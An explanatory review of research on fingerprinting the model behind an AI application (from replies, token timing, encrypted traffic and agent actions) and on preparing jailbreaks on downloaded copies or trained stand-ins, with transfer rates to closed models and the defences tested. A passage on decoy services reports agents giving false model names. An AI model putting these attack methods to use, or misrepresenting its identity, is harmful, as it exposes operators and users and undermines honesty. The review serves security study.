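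The researchers collected 240,000 conversations with assistants built from six base models and 40 system prompts. They trained a linear classifier on the assistants' replies, using the frequency of words and character sequences along with features such as punctuation and reply length. It identified the base model with 98% accuracy from a few turns. It also distinguished two models from the same family, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, with 95% accuracy.

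The 98% is higher than LLMmap's 95%, but the task was much easier. The classifier chose among six models rather than 42, and every model ran at the same temperature. White and colleagues also tested it by cross-validation over the whole collection. Unlike LLMmap's makers, they describe holding back system prompts only for a separate task. The result still shows that ordinary conversation is enough to identify a model from a short list. An attacker with enough time could build the training set, since every candidate model is available to run or rent.

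White and colleagues also tried their methods on the public assistants of five airlines, but none of the airlines disclosed its base model, so the researchers could not check whether they had identified it correctly. Instead, they tested whether a second classifier could tell that two conversations came from the same assistant. They replaced the airlines' names, destinations and flight numbers so that the classifier could not use them to identify the assistant. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a pair of conversations with the same assistant higher than a pair with different ones, which is 0.5 for guessing. The classifier reached 0.87 on a single pair of short excerpts and 0.93 when the researchers pooled 50.

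This matching can show when something has changed, though it doesn't name the model. White and colleagues suggest it for customers who want to know whether a vendor has quietly replaced the model they pay for. An attacker could use it to learn that an earlier identification is out of date. The matching was less accurate when two assistants shared a base model and differed only in their system prompts, with an AUC of 0.77 for one pair of conversations and 0.94 for 50. In long conversations, excerpts from the first six turns gave an AUC of 0.87, while later excerpts gave 0.77.

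### Timing and network traffic

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and most chat services send the text as it is generated. The pauses between tokens depend on the model and on the machine that runs it. An observer, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's wireless network, can measure these pauses even when the traffic is encrypted, as it is on almost any website. Users of an application can also measure them on their own connection.

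In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to recognise models from these pauses. They worked with 16 small language models and ten proprietary ones, on a single machine, over a local network, over a remote network and through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts the traffic again and sends it through an extra server. They measured performance by F1, which combines how many of a model's recordings the classifier recognises with how often it is right when it names that model. The average F1 across models was 85% for recordings from a different day than the training data, 74% across different networks and 71% through a VPN. Network delays blur the rhythm, so the method gets worse the more conditions differ from those in which the observer trained the classifier.

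The size of the packets reveals more than their timing. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, record a conversation as a series of packets:

F = {(t_i, s_i, d_i)}, for i = 1 to n

For each packet i, t_i is the time at which it passes, s_i its size and d_i its direction. Encryption hides the words but not these three values. The researchers ran ten open-weight models on their own server, asked each model 60 questions, 100 times each, and trained a classifier on statistics from the 60,000 recordings. The classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy.

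The most useful statistics described bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. With one recording of each question per model, burst statistics alone gave 94.2% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for all 168 statistics together, 66.5% for timing alone and about 30% for the total amount of data. Bursts are informative because the server sends each new piece of text as a separate message, and the sizes of these messages depend on how the model divides text into pieces and what it writes.

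Pouryousef and colleagues also measured the information in each group of statistics directly. Telling ten equally likely models apart takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and the number of bytes in the bursts supplied about 3.02 bits. The classifier may have learned a feature of the server software, however, because the smallest burst in a response hardly varied for any given model but took eight different sizes across the ten models. The researchers suggest that the software may add closing messages or metadata that differ by model. If those messages contain the model's name, for instance, their length would identify the model on this server and perhaps on no other.

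The researchers interpret the fingerprint as belonging to the whole serving system, and they recorded all ten models on the same server. A vendor runs its models on different hardware and software, so an attacker would probably have to collect training data from that vendor's service. An application also puts its own server between the model and the user. If that server waits for the complete answer before passing it on, the user's connection no longer shows the rhythm.

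Accuracy also dropped when the conditions changed. Wrapping the questions in additional instructions reduced it from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the temperature reduced it to between 75% and 89%, depending on the setting. Adding more candidates had a smaller effect, with 98.5% accuracy for five models and 92% for 20. The attacker must have recordings of every candidate, because the classifier always picks one of the recorded models. The classifier could still tell models apart after further training. Two of the ten had the same Qwen3-14B base, and it recognised 100% of the recordings from one and 96.7% from the other. This helps an attacker identify a particular derivative, but it also means that a recording of the base may not help to recognise a derivative the attacker has never seen.

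### The actions of agents

An agent leaves traces on every system it uses. A website can record which pages the agent opens, how long it waits between clicks and what it types into a form. To identify the model from these traces, an observer must control a system the agent visits, but doesn't need to see its conversation with the user. *Say Shibboleth*, by Pasquini and colleagues, reviews several studies of this kind. Lugoloobi and colleagues identified which of 14 models was driving a web-browsing agent from the actions and timings that a website recorded. Ediga and Chattopadhyay identified the model family behind a hacking agent from the commands it typed on a decoy machine, and were right in 98% of sessions. Their test covered only seven models, one from each family, and a single hacking scenario.

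Other studies in the review need more access because the researchers give the agent its instructions. Wang and colleagues tested 36 models by giving coding agents programming tasks and identifying the model from how it solved them. Zhao and colleagues told agents to copy ambiguous text into a software tool and watched how they repaired the resulting errors.

*Say Shibboleth* falls between these approaches, because the observer can't instruct the agent but can design the service it tries to use. The decoy services appeared to hold passwords and keys useful to an attacking agent. One service required the agent to state which model it was running on before opening a session. It then required short pieces of writing, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, before releasing the keys.

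Agents often gave false names, just as chatbots do when a user asks. Agents driven by 13 of the 15 models claimed at least once to run on an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In about a third of all attacks, the agent gave at least one false name, and in a quarter of all attacks it gave both the true name and a false one. The researchers therefore ignored placeholders and names on a list of common false answers, and took the first name that remained. This identified the right model in 89% of attacks, compared with 76% when they took the first answer.

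When an agent gave no usable name, the system compared its writing with that of known models. It represented each text by its short character sequences, averaged the texts from one attack and looked for the known model with the most similar average. Adding a new model requires a few recorded attacks and no retraining. On its own, this method identified the right model in 45% of attacks on one service and 54% on another, and the right model was among the top three in 67% and 78%. The whole system's 90% average therefore depends mostly on agents giving their real names.

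To test this dependence, the researchers told agents running on six of the models to give a false name, and the agents complied in 92% of attacks. Identification by name fell from 95% to 8%, while identification from the writing barely changed, from 81% to 77%. The combined system also fell to 8%, because it accepted any plausible name. It recovered to 79% when the researchers changed it to accept a name only if it belonged to one of the 15 models on file, and to use the writing otherwise. A false name chosen from among the 15 could defeat that rule. The 77% also comes from only six models and a single task. Across all 15 models and seven tasks, identification from the writing was correct in only 54% of attacks on the same service.

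The decoys were also harder to spot than an openly hostile request. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the required field with a prompt injection asking the agent to report its model. Every agent recognised the injection, and none of the 30 attacks produced the true name, compared with 14 of 15 attacks using the ordinary-looking field.

Pasquini and colleagues also identified the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools and runs its commands. Some harnesses hide part of a password before the model sees it, and each has its own time limit for commands. A decoy service can detect the hidden part from the password that comes back, and measure the time limit by holding a request open until the harness ends it. Fixed rules based on such differences identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of attacks. Knowing the harness could help someone who wants to attack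 the agent, because the harness determines which tools the model can use and how it sees their output.

Someone who wants to attack a company's agent could set up a similar decoy and wait for the agent to use it, but the experiments don't show how well that would work. The agents tested had been told to break in, so they had a strong reason to fill in any form that blocked them. An agent that compares flights has less reason to state its model or write a risk assessment, so a website may have to identify it from its clicks and timing alone.

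## Jailbreaks prepared on a downloaded copy

Suppose the airline's assistant runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and an outsider finds this out. The outsider can download the same model and develop a jailbreak on their own machine. The airline would then see the identification questions, if there were any, and later the finished prompt, but none of the failed attempts in between.

### What the copy offers and what it lacks

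An attacker who sees only the assistant's replies learns little from a refusal, because it doesn't show whether the prompt nearly worked. With a downloaded copy of the model, the attacker can read the probability of any answer, including one the model declines to give, and a program can use the gradients to improve the prompt in many small steps. The best-known program of this kind is GCG, published by Zou and colleagues in 2023, which tries many thousands of wordings to produce one jailbreak. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a study of fully transparent models, notes that white-box attacks are highly effective and can outperform the best black-box ones.

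Thousands of near-identical prompts would stand out in the airline's logs. The downloaded copy has no operator to keep logs, limit queries or ban an account, so the attacker pays only for computing time.

But the copy is only the model, and the application adds several things that the attacker can't download. The airline's system prompt may tell the model to discuss only flights, and a jailbreak that worked on the copy may fail under that instruction. Retrieved documents surround the attacker's words with text that wasn't there during preparation. A filter is a separate program, so the attacker can't learn from the copy what it blocks. If the airline has trained the model further, its parameters differ from the copy's, so the attacker computed gradients on a slightly different network.

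Further training can also help the attacker. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that even harmless further training can destabilise a model's safeguards, and that safety tests often cover only the original model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) notes that organisations may reuse derivative models published by strangers without repeating the original safety training. The airline's version may therefore refuse fewer requests than the downloaded copy.

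An attacker who only wants text the model refuses to write has little reason to attack the airline. *Can Open Be Too Open?* cites research in which a small amount of further training cheaply removed an open-weight model's refusals, and the attacker can do the same to the downloaded copy. Jailbreaking the application makes sense when the attacker wants something the copy can't provide, such as an embarrassing answer under the airline's name, access to the tools its agent controls, or free use of its computers.

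### Testing derivatives the attacker has never seen

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether a jailbreak survives the airline's further training. They assume that the attacker has the base model's parameters and knows the derivative was built on it, but can't query the derivative before the attack. Most outsiders face a looser limit, since they can at least talk to the assistant. Knowing the base is sometimes realistic, because Replit and Phind, two makers of coding tools, have publicly named the open-weight models they built on. In other cases the attacker would first have to identify the base, a step the experiment doesn't include.

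The researchers chose eight base models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families, most of them with about 7 billion parameters. They trained each one further on five public datasets, two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics, which gave 40 derivatives. Then they took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test collection, and prepared a jailbreak prompt for each on the base model alone. They measured the result by the transfer success rate:

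TSR = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ Judge(f_base(x_i)) ∧ Judge(f_k(x_i)) ]

Here x_i is the prompt for request i, N is the number of prompts, and f_base(x_i) and f_k(x_i) are the answers of the base model and of derivative k. Judge is a language model that decides whether an answer carries out the harmful request. The ∧ means "and", so a prompt counts only if it works on both models. A rate of 70% means that 70 of the 100 prepared prompts jailbroke both the base model and the derivative.

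Without a jailbreak, the base models and the derivatives refused nearly all of the requests, so the further training had not noticeably damaged the derivatives' safeguards, and any success came from the jailbreak prompts.

The researchers compared several kinds of attacker. One uses ready-made techniques that need no model to prepare, such as role-play or translation into another language. Another runs GCG on the base model, and a third runs GCG on the derivative itself, which an outsider couldn't do. Their own attack searches for prompts that affect the base model's internals in much the same way as prompts known to keep working after further training. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, over the five derivatives of each base model. For the ready-made techniques, it shows the best of three.

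| Base model | Ready-made technique | GCG on the base | GCG on the derivative | Their attack, on the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.4 | 24.4 | 47.4 | 69.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 25.4 | 9.4 | 29.6 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.0 | 12.4 | 34.8 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17.4 | 17.2 | 43.8 | 89.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 21.8 | 17.8 | 48.4 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 30.0 | 59.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 14.2 | 24.4 | 65.0 | 67.2 |
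| Baichuan2-7B | 21.2 | 39.6 | 70.2 | 85.6 |

GCG is between a third and just over half as effective when the attacker has the base model instead of the derivative. GCG run on the base beats the best ready-made technique for only five of the eight bases, so knowing the base model's name is not much use to an attacker who only runs a standard program on it.

The researchers' own attack did much better, and even beat GCG run with full access to the derivative. That doesn't prove that knowing the base was responsible, because their attack is also stronger on Llama-2-7B itself, where it succeeded on 87% of the requests and GCG on 45%. The gain in the last column therefore reflects both a better search and inherited weaknesses.

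Further training did make the attack less effective. On Gemma-7B, the new attack jailbroke the base model on all 100 requests but its derivatives on only 67.2% on average, even though the derivatives had no added defenses.

The rate also stayed high under other kinds of further training. With LoRA, a light form of further training, it was 66 to 85% across the eight bases. An additional round of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer, lowered the rate by 5 to 13 percentage points. Storing the parameters at lower precision, as operators often do to save memory, made little difference. The rate was 58 to 85% for derivatives of three smaller models, which had 1.1 to 3 billion parameters. It was 52 to 64% for derivatives of two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, but the researchers had trained these only with LoRA, and they note that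 full retraining at that size might give a different result.

### Whether it has to be the right base

To test how much knowing the base helps the attacker, Tan and colleagues used the same attack to prepare prompts on the wrong base models, then tried them on the same derivatives. These prompts often succeeded more than 60% of the time. The right base was still usually the best choice, but prompts prepared on Qwen-7B worked better on DeepSeek derivatives than on Qwen's own.

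Success with the wrong base model also depended on which model it was. Prompts prepared on Llama-2-13B succeeded only about 37% of the time on average against derivatives of other bases, while those prepared on Qwen-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B worked widely.

These figures weaken the case for identifying the model first. An attacker who uses this method without knowing the airline's base model could prepare on Qwen2.5-7B and still have a fair chance of success.

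The base seems to matter more for simpler attacks. One method in the comparison runs GCG on two models at once, Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B, and sends the resulting prompts to every target. It reached 40.2% on derivatives of Llama-2-7B and between 0.6 and 21.8% on derivatives of the other seven bases. Tan and colleagues list it among the methods that need no knowledge of the base, but it did well where one of its two models happened to match the base.

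Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, also found that results depended strongly on the base. They studied merged models, which developers make by blending the parameters of several derivatives into one model, without new training. For each of six bases, they trained five derivatives, merged three to make the attacker's stand-in and merged the other two to make the target. They repeated this for every possible choice of two derivatives for the target, which gave ten targets per base. The attacker knew the base but not which derivatives the target contained or how its maker had blended them.

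Their attack searches for one piece of text that works even on the most resistant blend the attacker can construct. It succeeded on 61 to 89% of requests, depending on the base model, while the merged models refused every request without a jailbreak. The success rate stayed between 57 and 69% across six merging methods. The same text worked much less often on merged models built from a different base model.

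The two results point to different conclusions, possibly because the attack on merged models aims for text that works across a single family and so may pick up weaknesses peculiar to that family, whereas the other attack may rely more on weaknesses that many models share. The papers come from overlapping teams and use most of the same base models, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. The merged models were also easier to attack than the individual derivatives they were made from, which suggests that merging itself weakens refusals. The 61 to 89% range should therefore not be applied to derivatives in general.

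Jailbreaks do not always transfer better between models of the same family. *JailBound* (2026) reports that prompts prepared on Qwen2.5-14B worked about as often on several Llama models (24 to 50%) as on smaller Qwen2.5 models (35 to 50%). Developers usually train each size in a family separately rather than deriving one from another. An attacker who knows only that an application runs on some Qwen model may gain little from practising on a Qwen model of the wrong size.

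### Why weaknesses carry over

Each layer of a model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to the next layer. Tan and colleagues tested whether the base model's representations alone could predict which jailbreaks would also work on a derivative. They labelled each prompt by whether it had worked on several derivatives, trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the representation, and tested the classifier on a derivative left out of the training data.

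For Llama-2-7B, the classifier was at least about 75% accurate from roughly the fifteenth layer onwards. It was equally accurate when the unseen derivative specialised in mathematics and none of the others did. Whether a jailbreak will survive further training can therefore be partly predicted from the base model.

The proposed explanation is that safety training occupies a limited part of the representation, which ordinary further training leaves mostly unchanged. A prompt that gets around the safety training in the base model would then also get around it in the derivative. The classifier result is a correlation and doesn't establish this explanation, but it is consistent with another finding from the same work, that prompts prepared on one derivative of Llama-2-7B also worked, at a moderate rate, on its other derivatives. An attacker who can't find the base of the airline's model, but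 has found another published derivative of that base, could prepare prompts on that derivative instead.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) offer a broader explanation in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. In their experiments, a jailbreak was more likely to transfer between two models if it was strong to begin with and the models represented text similarly. A derivative closely resembles its base, so jailbreaks are more likely to transfer between them. But models trained separately by different companies can also resemble each other, which would explain why a jailbreak prepared on the wrong base often works nearly as well.

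Speech recognition systems can also inherit weaknesses from a public base model. *TransferBreaker* (2026) studies systems that a company has trained privately from such a base. The attacker uses the base to compute small changes to a recording that make the private system mishear it. Adding recordings altered this way to the company's training data protected the system much better than the usual method, which computes the changes on the system being trained. Knowing the base therefore also helps the defender, who can train against the attack an outsider is most likely to prepare.

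### How far the numbers reach

In the main experiment, Tan and colleagues tested the prompts on the derivatives alone, whereas the airline's assistant would add a system prompt and perhaps a filter. They also tested a few such additions one at a time. A system prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly lowered the success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points for seven of the eight bases, and by 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B. A filter that rejects improbable text blocked none of the prompts, because they read like ordinary language. No test combined several defenses or included a filter that checks the model's output. Such a filter could stop a harmful answer however the attacker obtained it.

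The operator could also teach the derivative to refuse harmful requests. When the researchers added 1,000 harmful requests with refusals to each derivative's training data, 52 to 75% of the prepared prompts still worked, a drop of 3 to 20 percentage points compared with no defence. Teaching the model to recognise the user's intent did somewhat better, with 47 to 72% of the prompts still working, as did disrupting harmful representations inside the model, with 48 to 67%.

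Only the researchers' own defence made a large difference, reducing the rate to between 16 and 34%. The operator secretly rearranges the base model's parameters before training it further, in a way that leaves its answers unchanged. The protection must therefore arise during the later training. The defence only makes sense for an operator who does that training and keeps the resulting model private.

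Automatic judging of success is another source of error. Angell and colleagues warn that weak judges greatly overstate how often jailbreaks transfer, for instance by counting answers that sound compliant but contain nothing harmful. To check their judge, Tan and colleagues had two people read 50 answers it had marked as successes, all from one derivative of Llama-2-7B. In 37, the model had given specific harmful content. The other 13 engaged with the request but were vague or incomplete. If the same proportion holds elsewhere, about a quarter of the reported successes would be of little use to someone who wanted the information, although they might still embarrass the airline.

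The attack also had an advantage in learning what survives further training. For each target, it learned from the other four derivatives of the same base, which the researchers had trained with the same settings as the target. A real attacker would have to use derivatives published by strangers, which might resemble the airline's model less. The number of derivatives seems to matter only moderately. Against one derivative of Llama-2-7B, the attack reached 59% when it learned from one other derivative and 67% when it learned from three.

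An attacker who can talk to the assistant can use its answers as well as the copy. When Tan and colleagues' attack did so, its success on the five derivatives of Llama-2-7B rose from 66–78% to 75–85%. PAIR and TAP, two established methods that only question the target, had success rates of 0–5% on the same derivatives. But Llama-2-7B is unusually resistant. On DeepSeek-7B without further training, PAIR succeeded on 47% of the requests and TAP on 33%. The copy therefore adds least to ordinary questioning when the model is easy to jailbreak anyway.

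The largest gap in the evidence is that all the base models in both papers date from 2023 and 2024, when developers had less experience in training models against this kind of attack. The more recent *JailBound* includes one newer open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, which was among the easiest to jailbreak with prompts prepared on Qwen2.5-14B, so a later release date doesn't guarantee resistance. But that test moved prompts between separate models and did not examine derivatives of Qwen3.5, so it doesn't show whether inheritance works the same way for them.

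Tan and colleagues also trained the derivatives only lightly. They went through each dataset once, which took about 45 minutes on eight graphics processors for a model with 7 billion parameters. Varying the learning rate and the number of passes on one of the derivatives hardly changed the result. A company can train its derivative much more, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. An attacker can download that base and prepare jailbreaks on it without limit, but the experiments on lightly trained derivatives provide little evidence of how many would still work on Composer 2.

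## Jailbreaks when the model cannot be downloaded

If the airline's assistant runs on a closed model such as GPT-4o, an attacker who finds this out can't download the model but can still test jailbreaks on it through OpenAI's own interface. The attacker can also prepare jailbreaks on a similar model that they control. Both options would be of little use if a single jailbreak worked on every model, a claim that researchers have disputed since 2023.

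### Testing on the vendor's interface

Some jailbreak methods need no gradients. A program sends the model a prompt, reads the answer, revises the prompt and tries again. Pasquini and colleagues argue that running this loop on the model vendor's interface also avoids any rate limit on the application. They didn't test this, since their demonstration used an open-weight model.

Methods of this kind work on vendors' interfaces. *NeuroStrike* (Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues, from a February 2026 security conference) compared three of them on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 1.5 Pro. PAIR jailbroke the models on 10 to 55% of harmful requests, TAP on 8 to 32% and Puzzler on 73 to 86%. Without a jailbreak, about 1% of the requests worked.

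Such methods can take many attempts. Mu, He and colleagues (2024) tested PAIR against GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring*. It succeeded on 84% of requests but sent an average of 140 messages per request, 27 of which Meta's Prompt Guard filter classified as jailbreaks. The airline might well notice such traffic on its help page.

If the attacker uses OpenAI's own interface, OpenAI may notice the attempts instead of the airline. Mu and colleagues point out that vendors can block unsafe requests and look for repeated refusals, and that attackers leave traces in their messages, network addresses and timing. A vendor may also know who pays for the account, whereas a visitor to the airline's page can be anonymous. If the vendor closes the account, the attacker needs another. OpenAI would still receive the messages if the attacker went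 through the airline, because the airline's software forwards each one to OpenAI's servers, but they would arrive among the airline's ordinary traffic.

Vendors' API limits can also hinder attacks. Mu and colleagues compared their work with PAL, a rival method that makes about 6,100 calls per request, using its published results because API limits made PAL hard to rerun. It is less clear how often vendors catch someone rehearsing an attack. Mu and colleagues ran Prompt Guard themselves, so their count shows what a vendor could detect but doesn't establish what OpenAI detected.

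A jailbreak that works in rehearsal may still fail against the airline's application, because the vendor's interface, like a downloaded copy, lacks what the airline has added. Even one vendor's products can differ, as Zou and colleagues noticed in their 2023 paper on GCG. Claude's chat page seemed to filter messages before they reached the model, while Anthropic's programming interface did not. Mu and colleagues found that jailbreaks prepared on other models did worse against newer releases, so an attacker who knows the model's name but not its release may be rehearsing on the wrong one.

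### A stand-in from the same developer

Rehearsing jailbreaks on the closed model leaves harmful requests in the vendor's records. An attacker can instead prepare jailbreaks on an open-weight stand-in and send only the finished prompts to the closed model. Knowing which closed model the application uses helps the attacker choose a stand-in. Wu and colleagues, for example, used Google's open-weight Gemma 3 as a stand-in for its closed Gemini models because the two share an architecture and a training approach.

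Their attack is based on the idea that safety training concentrates a model's refusals in a few units of the network, which they call safety neurons. In the open-weight models they examined, these made up less than 0.6% of the units in the relevant layers. The researchers trained a language model to write prompts that got harmful answers from Gemma while barely activating its safety neurons, then sent those prompts to Gemini.

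The prompts worked on 55% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash, 49% to Flash-Lite and 56% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Handwritten jailbreaks worked on 5 to 16%. The paper's headline average of 63.7% is higher because it includes two open-weight targets, one of which was also its own stand-in. Puzzler did better than these prompts on all three Gemini models, but it adapts its prompts to the target's answers, so the attacker has to query the target while refining them, which a stand-in avoids.

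It is less certain that the attack worked on Gemini because Gemini is related to Gemma. Wu and colleagues also tried their Gemma-based generator on xAI's Grok-3-beta, which has no known open-weight relative. It succeeded on 44% of requests, only 5 to 12 percentage points below the Gemini results, while plain requests and handwritten jailbreaks each succeeded on 2.5%. They did not report preparing prompts on an unrelated model and sending them to Gemini, which would settle the question. Outsiders also can't check whether Gemini has the same safety neurons as Gemma.

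### A stand-in trained on the target's answers

An attacker can also make a stand-in more like the target, as Mu and colleagues did with ShadowBreak. They sent the target harmless requests, such as one for an apple pie recipe, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the answers. They then prepared jailbreaks on the retrained model with GCG and with AutoDAN, a program that evolves prompts from handwritten jailbreaks. For each harmful request, they sent the target three of these prompts and counted a success if any worked. The table shows the success rate, in per cent, on 50 AdvBench requests.

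| Program and stand-in | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, stand-in as released | 0 | 0 |
| GCG, trained on 1,000 answers | 46 | 2 |
| GCG, trained on 20,000 answers | 92 | 2 |
| AutoDAN, stand-in as released | 32 | 30 |
| AutoDAN, trained on 1,000 answers | 80 | 40 |
| AutoDAN, trained on 20,000 answers | 80 | 50 |

The training made a large difference against GPT-3.5 Turbo. With AutoDAN and 1,000 answers, the attack came close to PAIR's success rate, and Prompt Guard flagged an average of 1.5 messages per request instead of 27. The gain was small against GPT-4o mini, released in 2024. On a second set of more specific and realistic requests, no version of the attack had a success rate above 5% against GPT-4o mini.

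Whether the attack worked depended on the starting model. The researchers also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B, the older GPT-2 XL and a version of Llama 3 without chat training on the same 20,000 answers. GCG jailbroke each of these stand-ins on at least 96% of requests, but none of the prompts it found worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mu and colleagues have no theory of why training on harmless answers sometimes helps.

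The link that Angell and colleagues found between similarity and transfer offers a partial explanation. They compared 20 open-weight models by recording how each one represents 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that the model represents most similarly, and linked the prompt to each of them. The similarity of two models is the share of links they have in common:

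m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

G and G′ are the two models' sets of links, so m is 1 if the models agree on every neighbour and 0 if they agree on none. Across all 380 pairs of source and target models, jailbreaks always transferred well between very similar models. They also transferred well between some dissimilar ones, so high similarity appears sufficient but not necessary for good transfer.

Angell and colleagues then deliberately increased the similarity. In three pairs of open-weight models from different developers, they trained one model on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. This made the two more similar, and jailbreaks prepared on the trained model worked better on the other. The researchers also included some of the trained model's own earlier refusals in the training data so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. An attacker cannot develop jailbreaks on a stand-in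 that refuses nothing, which may be one reason why GPT-2 XL, a model without safety training, was no use to Mu and colleagues.

Knowing the model's name makes the answers easier to collect. An attacker could buy 20,000 harmless answers from the vendor, and the requests would look much like any other customer's. Sending that many requests to the airline's assistant would be conspicuous, and an assistant restricted to flights would decline to give the apple pie recipe.

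### The claim that one jailbreak works on every model

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intra-model transfer, where a suffix also works with other requests to the same model, from inter-model transfer, where it also works on another model. An attacker who skips identifying the model needs inter-model transfer.

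Zou and colleagues reported both kinds in 2023. They used GCG to prepare suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco models, then sent them to closed models. They counted a request as jailbroken if any of several suffixes worked. By that measure, they jailbroke GPT-3.5 on 87% of requests, Google's PaLM 2 on 66% and GPT-4 on 47%, but Claude 2 on only 2%. They suspected that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. If so, Vicuna was already a stand-in trained on its target, and the best-known evidence for universal jailbreaks partly reflects a lucky choice of stand-in. Mu and colleagues failed with Vicuna, which counts against this explanation, although they attacked a later release of GPT-3.5.

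Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open-weight models. They prepared suffixes on the same Vicuna and Guanaco models and measured

ΔASR = max(0, ASR with the suffix − ASR without it)

where ASR, the attack success rate, is the share of requests that get a harmful answer. Subtracting the rate without the suffix avoids crediting the suffix with requests the model would have answered anyway. The average ΔASR was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Preparing suffixes on the resistant models didn't help. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat and the reverse, and even suffixes that the researchers prepared directly on the 13B model raised its harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points.

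The difference seems to come from the safety training. The resistant models were trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only to imitate good answers also refused harmful requests, but suffixes easily jailbroke them, and more of the suffixes prepared on other models worked on them.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier success on GPT-3.5 and found little transfer to GPT-4. They draw no firm conclusions from either model, because OpenAI might have patched the models against known suffixes and they couldn't see the models' filters or system prompts. They softened their claim from "not universal" to "not consistently transferable" in the published version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). Suffixes that work on many models may exist, but GCG doesn't find them reliably.

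### Why suffixes fail on other models

Ball and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models, using 10,000 suffixes for each of four open-weight models. They started from the refusal direction v, the difference between a model's average representation of harmful requests and its average representation of harmless ones. A suffix's push is the distance it moves a request back along this direction:

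push = ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a_s, v⟩

Here, a is the model's representation of the request alone, a_s is its representation of the request with the suffix, and the angle brackets denote how far a representation points along v. Suffixes with a larger push transferred more often, and requests that pointed less strongly towards refusal were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests predicted transfer only weakly.

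They also found that suffixes can transfer better in one direction than the other. Suffixes prepared on Llama 3.2, which resists jailbreaks better, worked more often on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. This fits the failures that Meade and colleagues saw, because Qwen was the easiest of the four models to jailbreak, and their hardest targets had all had stronger safety training.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the failures to how much importance the model gives each part of the prompt. A long suffix draws the source model's attention away from the harmful words. In one example, the suffix accounted for 63% of the perceived importance on the source model but only 35% on the target, which could still recognise the harmful request.

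In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute poor transfer between models to the way GCG searches. GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer with an exact phrase, but models differ in how they would naturally word and format that opening, so the search settles on text that fits the way one model answers. Relaxing this requirement raised the average success rate on seven other models from 18.4% to 50.3%. The table shows the results for prompts prepared on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as percentages of 200 requests.

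| Target | GCG | Relaxed search |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8 | 72.2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.2 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4 | 5.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3 | 10.7 |

Yi was the only target with a success rate close to the 50.3% average. Jailbreaks worked on more than 70% of requests to three models and on about 20% or fewer to three others. A target's developer was a poor predictor of whether prompts would work on it. Prompts prepared on Llama-3-8B worked four times as often on Alibaba's Qwen2 as on Meta's own Llama-2, and prompts prepared on Llama-2 worked on 82% of requests to Qwen2 but only 5% to Llama-3. An attacker who chooses a stand-in from the same developer can't count on the success that Wu and colleagues had with Gemini.

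### Closed models of 2025 and 2026

Suffixes optimised on small open-weight models rarely work against recent closed ones. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GCG suffixes optimised on Qwen3-8B worked on 2.0% of requests to OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.7% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that an improved suffix optimised on Vicuna had an 82% success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo but a low one against GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. An attack developed on an old model can therefore seem universal if it is not tested on newer ones.

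*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports the same pattern for prompt injections. Suffixes prepared on Qwen3-4B succeeded about 25 to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at up to 7.7%.

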